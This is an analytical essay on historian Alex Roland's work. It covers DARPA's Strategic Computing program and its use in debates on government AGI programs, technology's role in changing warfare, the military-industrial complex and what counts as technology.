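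Schwartz's critique of AI, which Roland calls "penetrating and robust", has held up only in part. Schwartz argued in 1987 that AI had no "unifying principles of self organization" and, correctly, that expert systems were just clever programs for narrow jobs. He also suspected that researchers might have to build many separate systems, each for a particular kind of reasoning. But researchers now use much the same methods to train neural networks for images, speech and text, and a single model can often handle all three.

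In 2002 Roland wrote that AI did things nobody had imagined in 1983 but still could not do what Strategic Computing had promised. By late 2026, AI can do most of what the program promised. General-purpose models interpret pictures, hold spoken conversations and reason through long technical problems. Roland had also warned, correctly, that the technologies might take decades to mature. The program's parallel computers were closer to what AI needed than most of its AI research was. But the program deserves only a little of the credit, since private companies did most of the later work, much of it on chips designed for computer graphics.

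### A precedent for government AI programs

The book has also found readers among people who debate how governments should fund research. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* uses it to explain why Cooper insisted on applications. Another Good Science Project essay quotes it on contracting laws, which anyone hoping to copy the DARPA of the 1960s would first have to deal with. DARPA managers used to invite proposals by contacting researchers they knew, but in the 1980s they had to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids.

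Others use the program as a warning. Emma Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, tells the story much as Roland does and urges the Pentagon not to overpromise again. Carchidi draws on her account to oppose a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project-scale program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He thinks Washington is putting too much faith in neural networks, as it once did in expert systems, and should support hybrids that combine them with explicit rules. The comparison is weaker than it looks because expert systems did not become general when they got faster computers, while neural networks have kept improving with more computing power. They have also improved at reasoning, which Carchidi lists among their lasting weaknesses. His remedy also requires officials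 to guess which method will succeed next, much as Kahn had to in 1983.

*The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (2026) cites the book for nearly the opposite lesson, that Strategic Computing laid out the framework for the advances of later decades, including Apple's voice assistant Siri. This gives the program too much credit. Siri came out of a different DARPA project, which began ten years after Strategic Computing ended, and Roland claims only that the program produced some important components.

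Benson Pham (2026), in *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, proposes a national consortium of government and industry to prepare the way for AGI. He cites DARPA's successes as a model but leaves out Strategic Computing, which is probably the closest precedent because it was a large DARPA program to build intelligent machines, justified by a foreign rival. Pham wants independent audits and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue, which is close to what Roland recommended. He also wants to release money as projects reach milestones. DARPA tried something similar with the army's vehicle, setting a schedule of public demonstrations. Martin Marietta, the contractor, increasingly worked on whatever the next demonstration required and neglected more general abilities. One company's obstacle-avoidance software was so specialized that it worked only on roads, and the engineers could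 not even test it in a parking lot.

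## Technology, war and the military-industrial complex

Roland conceded that technology seemed to have driven the story of Strategic Computing. He makes a bolder claim that technology has been the most important agent of change in warfare throughout recorded history. At MIT in 2024, he argued that only the technology is new in each age, while the other things a commander has to master (strategy, tactics, logistics, communication and training) present much the same problems.

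Roland had made the case at greater length in *War and Technology* (2009), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia. He distinguishes war, a condition that a state can be in, from warfare, which is what its armed forces do in the field. He argues that technology shapes warfare, but he considers war itself timeless and sees little sign that new weapons have ever changed the human nature behind it.

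Roland asks readers to imagine Alexander the Great and the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu commanding coalition forces in Afghanistan in 2008. Both men would understand surprise, terrain and concentration of force, and Alexander had fought in Afghanistan himself. But neither could make sense of drones, satellites or GPS, and Roland thinks a sergeant on their staff would make better use of the equipment.

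The example makes technology look more exceptional than it is. Alexander would also have to cope with reporters, laws about whom he could kill, and elected governments that could withdraw their troops, and these might well take him longer to get used to than GPS.

### Chariots and the open door

Roland tests the thesis on chariots, which he considers perhaps the most dominant weapon before the nuclear age. They appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, and states from Egypt to Mesopotamia either adopted them or stopped competing in wars with other states. A class of chariot warriors, the Maryannu, sold their services to the highest bidder. Kings built huge chariot forces, with crews to supply and repair them. In 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and Hittites fought an indecisive battle at Kadesh with an estimated 5,000 chariots.

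The chariot had lost its dominance within a century, and historians disagree about why. William McNeill thought that iron weapons enabled foot soldiers to resist it. Robert Drews connects the decline with the wars, raids and migrations across the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE. Roland adds that the cost of horses and chariots may have bankrupted the states that kept them, or that infantry may have found better tactics.

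Roland uses the chariot's fall to show that even a seemingly irresistible weapon does not determine history. But the fall is also a problem for his main thesis, because only McNeill's explanation of it is clearly technological, and if new infantry tactics defeated the chariot, then tactics are not timeless.

Roland's model of how technology brings about change comes from Lynn White Jr., a medieval historian who wrote about the stirrup in 1962. White argued that the stirrup let an armored horseman put his weight behind a lance, and that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel took church land to support such horsemen, which helped produce feudalism. Critics accused White of technological determinism, but he had called the stirrup a catalyst that had this effect only because of what was already in Frankish society. He wrote that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through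 it. Other historians doubted that the stirrup had mattered so much in the eighth century, but the door metaphor does not depend on White being right about that.

Between the world wars, any industrial country could build military aircraft. Britain and the United States, which were separated from their likely enemies by water, developed long-range bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters to protect their armies.

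Roland adds that somebody also has to open the door. His example is Greek fire, which an engineer from Syria named Kallinikos brought to the Byzantines, hoping they would use it against the Muslims. Histories that mention Kallinikos tend to describe him as arriving from nowhere with a weapon that changes the war. Roland would rather ask how he came by the formula, why he offered it to the Byzantines, and why they made it a state secret.

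Roland returned to determinism in *Is military technology deterministic?* (2020), a response to two other military historians, Kelly DeVries and David Zimmerman. He concludes that nothing in human behavior is deterministic and recommends wording that would let historians avoid the argument. DeVries had proposed separating a weapon's effectiveness from its invincibility and its decisiveness. The distinction is useful because a weapon can work well without being unbeatable, and can win battles without deciding a war.

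Roland's two positions are consistent. By determinism he means inevitability, and technology can be the largest of many causes without making any result inevitable. But few historians would defend determinism in so strict a sense, and rejecting it leaves open the harder question of how much choice people really have. A Bronze Age king could refuse to buy chariots, but only if he was willing to stop competing with his neighbors. Roland did little to clarify this in 2009, when he wrote that technology "governs" warfare and then that it "presides in warfare, but it does not rule."

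### The hydrogen bomb

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Roland's distinction between war and warfare, because he believes they have prevented wars. In *Technology and War*, a paper for a June 1997 conference on the study of war, he reports that deaths from war fell by 82 percent between 1950 and 1995, and he credits technology for the decline. The hydrogen bomb made enormous destructive power affordable, and long-range missiles made it impossible to stop. He says that together they formed the first weapon in history that its owners dared not use.

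Roland starts from *A Study of War* (1942) by Quincy Wright, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Wright divided the history of war into animal, primitive, civilized and modern stages. He saw society as the main force behind primitive war, the system of rival states behind civilized war, and technology behind modern war, which he dated from about 1500. But he also insisted that politics, economics, culture and religion still drove people to fight. Roland points out that the four stages imply a technological determinism that contradicts the rest of Wright's analysis. He then asks whether his own claim about nuclear weapons goes even further than Wright's.

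The figures do not fully support the claim that nuclear weapons caused the fall in war deaths after 1950. The Korean War began that year, so a comparison that starts then will show a steep fall. Nuclear weapons are a good explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. They explain much less about civil wars, which caused a large share of the deaths after 1950, because nobody was threatening to use nuclear weapons in them.

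In *War and Technology* (2016), a short introduction to the subject, Roland expects nuclear weapons and evenly matched arsenals to deter wars between developed states indefinitely, barring a technological breakthrough. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against this. Both were industrial states with tanks, artillery and aircraft of largely Soviet design, though Russia had far more of them and only Russia had nuclear weapons. Deterrence may still have helped keep Russia and NATO from fighting each other.

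### Politics, culture and organization

Hew Strachan, a British military historian, gives technology a smaller role. In *War and Technology*, an article in the French journal *Politique étrangère*, Strachan (2026) says that new technology has changed how armies fight battles without overturning the principles of war. Roland would agree with that much. But Strachan also points out that Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who wrote between 1815 and 1830, thought the main causes of change in warfare were social and political.

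Clausewitz had good reason to think so. He had fought against Napoleon, whose armies used much the same muskets and cannon as the kings of the previous generation. The French Revolution had introduced mass conscription, one of the largest changes in the history of European warfare, and new weapons had little to do with it. Conscription gave France far larger armies, which could withstand heavier losses and fight for bigger aims, and France's enemies had to reform their own forces to keep up.

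The French Revolution counts directly against Roland's argument that technology is the only possible source of change in war because everything else is timeless. The size of armies, the way states raise them and the causes soldiers will die for have all changed a great deal. In his 2025 article for *Metode*, Roland divides the history of warfare by what powers the weapons: muscle, then chemical reactions, then charged particles. In this scheme the French Revolution falls in the middle of the chemical period and marks no break.

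Other critics put more weight on culture. In the 1990s many American officers and analysts believed that precision weapons, sensors and computer networks were bringing about a "revolution in military affairs". According to *Military Strategy Magazine*, the strategist Colin Gray complained that this discussion ignored war as a "political phenomenon and a social institution". Scholars later found that countries developed the new methods differently, partly because they had different ideas about how to fight. Roland's open-door metaphor allows for this cultural influence, and he too lists the revolution in military affairs among the innovations that failed to deliver the expected supremacy.

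The war in Ukraine has revived the argument. In the Swedish Defence University's *The war in Ukraine and the future of warfare* (2026), Niklas Nilsson discusses a new book on the war and says that command, logistics, training and organization matter at least as much as technological developments. He is talking mainly about what decides a war, while Roland's thesis is about what changes how people fight. Drones may have changed the fighting in Ukraine more than anything else, even if the side with better logistics wins.

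Roland sometimes blurs that line himself. He says the insurgents in Iraq lost their advantage only when the United States adjusted its technology, and he mentions training, morale, numbers, will and politics only as things that "also contributed". Most accounts also give a lot of credit to the extra troops sent in 2007 and to the Sunni tribes that turned against al-Qaeda.

Historians and sociologists who favor the social construction of technology raise the more basic question of whether technology is a separate cause at all. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). He found that missiles became more accurate because particular engineers, officers and laboratories wanted accuracy and won the arguments and budgets they needed to get it, not through a natural course of progress. The field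 takes this approach seriously. The Society for the History of Technology's *Leonardo da Vinci Medal Recipient 2022* honors MacKenzie for four decades of work on how technology interacts with politics, society, science and culture. Roland received the same medal a year later.

In a 2009 essay, Roland called technology the most important "outside force" acting on warfare. That is a poor description of a guided missile, which exists because an armed service ordered it, though it may fit the stirrup, which reached Europe from Asia. The essay cites MacKenzie's book, and Roland's account of the military-industrial complex supplies much of the evidence for MacKenzie's side.

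### The military-industrial complex since Eisenhower

Roland says the Second World War was the first in which the weapons in use at the end differed significantly from those at the beginning, though this is doubtful, since no army had tanks or fighter aircraft in 1914. The atomic bomb, jets, guided missiles and microwave radar made a deep impression, and some military leaders concluded that industrial production had won both world wars but innovation would win the next one.

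The American armed services made research and development permanent. They borrowed the idea of planned obsolescence from industry and set out to replace their own weapons before an enemy could match them. Roland describes this as a perpetual arms race with the status quo. In his January 1961 farewell address, President Eisenhower called the resulting arrangement the military-industrial complex and warned the country about it.

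Officers who want a new weapon pay companies and laboratories to invent it, and companies with a new idea look for officers who might want it. Both gain from the next contract, so the military-industrial complex can keep going without a conspiracy. In White's metaphor, the people who open the door and the people who go through it work together, and sometimes they change places. Roland warns that this may lead to an outcome that none of them would have chosen and that does not serve their interests.

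Roland first treated the subject at length in *The Military-Industrial Complex* (2001), a booklet for teachers and students that SHOT published with the American Historical Association. *Delta of Power* is formally a new edition of the booklet, though it is nearly 300 pages long. "Delta" probably has its mathematical meaning of a change in a quantity, because the book is about how the complex and its influence have changed.

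Roland (2021), in *Delta of Power*, describes the military-industrial complex as originally an American response to the Soviet Union. He says it won the technological arms race, but with a great deal of waste, fraud and abuse. He follows five sets of relationships: between civilians and the military, between industry and the state, among government agencies, between scientists and the state, and between technology and society. The table of contents also lists a chapter on the international arms trade.

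The second half of the book covers 1991 to 2020, which Roland divides into a "new world order" after the Soviet collapse, the war on terror, and the arrival of "a peer rival", presumably China. The complex had developed to build weapons for use against another superpower. After 2001 the United States was fighting insurgents who used homemade bombs, and then it had to prepare for a major rival again. Roland finds that the complex lost its cohesion in these years and that chance events did much to shape it. He thinks it still produces the most powerful arsenal in the world, but that its lead has narrowed.

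Roland's main conclusion is that the military-industrial complex still has significant influence in American life, but less than when Eisenhower spoke. The United States spends more than $1 trillion a year on national security, yet this is a smaller share of the federal budget, the economy and the world's military spending than during the Cold War. The defense budget alone equaled about 9 percent of the American economy in 1961 and less than 4 percent in 2020.

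Those shares measure the burden on taxpayers well, but they measure influence less well. Contractors lobby with dollars and members of Congress count the jobs in their districts, and neither the dollars nor the jobs shrink because the rest of the economy has grown. William Hartung and Ben Freeman take a much darker view in their book *The Trillion Dollar War Machine*. According to a review of the same title on the blog Bracing Views, they hold Congress complicit in the complex's growing power and in the wars it helps to pay for. The reviewer, who shares their alarm, adds that President Trump wants another $500 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. Even with that increase, military spending would probably take a smaller share of the economy than it did under Reagan, so both sides could cite the figures in their favor.

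If the military-industrial complex were racing only against the status quo, the end of the Soviet Union should have made little difference to it. Roland later found that its influence declined, which suggests that having a particular enemy mattered more than he had allowed in 2009.

Roland writes little about autonomous weapons or AI in these works. In the conclusion to his 2016 book, he lists autonomous weapon systems, robotic weapons, nanotechnology and "true drones" among the technologies of the near future. He adds that it is impossible to predict which technologies developed states will use. The drones in his 2009 essay are pilotless aircraft whose human operators may be thousands of miles away.

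### What counts as technology

Roland has argued for nearly thirty years that historians of technology are failing to explain technology to anyone outside their field. He published his SHOT presidential address as *What Hath Kranzberg wrought?* (1997), subtitled "Or, does the history of technology matter?" At that point he mainly wanted his colleagues to reach more readers. By the time he received the da Vinci Medal in 2023, he was also worried about the field's central word, "technology." The history of science consortium CHSTM, which held a discussion of the medal address, summarizes this worry in *Alex Roland's "A Centrifugal Maelstrom?"* as the question of whether the center still holds.

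In his 2024 talk at MIT, Roland argued that SHOT had lost sight of its founders' aim of explaining technology to other people. Kranzberg, the first editor of its journal, worried constantly about finding enough members and articles. Roland thinks his successors inherited that worry and came to care more about keeping the society and journal going than about their purpose. He also suspects that SHOT has stopped growing, though he admitted he had not had time to chart its membership or attendance.

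He blames part of the problem on what he calls "technology and" articles, which the title of the journal *Technology and Culture* encouraged. He suspects that an article on technology and justice will usually be more about justice than about technology. He grants that such work has enriched the field, but thinks it has also scattered the field's attention and often contains little about where technologies come from, how they work or what effects they have.

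Scholars have begun to call almost any method a technology. Roland has collected examples, including the technology of kindness, the technology of enchantment and the technology of the law. The historian Eric Schatzberg, who has traced the word's history, finds that people still confuse three of its meanings: the industrial arts, applied science, and technique in general. He calls the loosest usage "academic pretense", a phrase Roland quotes.

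The definition Roland taught at Duke is much narrower because it requires force to be applied to the material world. Schatzberg's own definition also requires people to be changing the material world, but it does not mention force. The force requirement fits weapons and engines well but fits fortifications less well, since a wall protects mostly by standing still. Yet Roland considers fortifications probably the most influential military technology before gunpowder. He could answer that the technology lies in building the wall.

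Roland does not want SHOT to adopt an official definition of technology, because it would divide the members without changing how other people use the word. He would rather the society ask authors to say what they mean by it, even if they disagree with everyone else, and favor articles and papers that focus on the technology itself. He also wants someone to survey what the journal published in the first 25 years of this century, as John Staudenmaier did for an earlier period. These are modest requests, and the survey would be especially useful because it could show whether he is right about the drift.

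Roland's favorite model is itself a "technology and" book, Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983), which showed that household appliances did not free American women from housework. Machines took over many of the chores that men, children and servants had done, but standards of cleanliness rose and the remaining work fell to the housewife. Roland thinks the book teaches as much about technology as about gender. It probably could not have done so without the social history, because the design of an appliance does not explain who does the housework.
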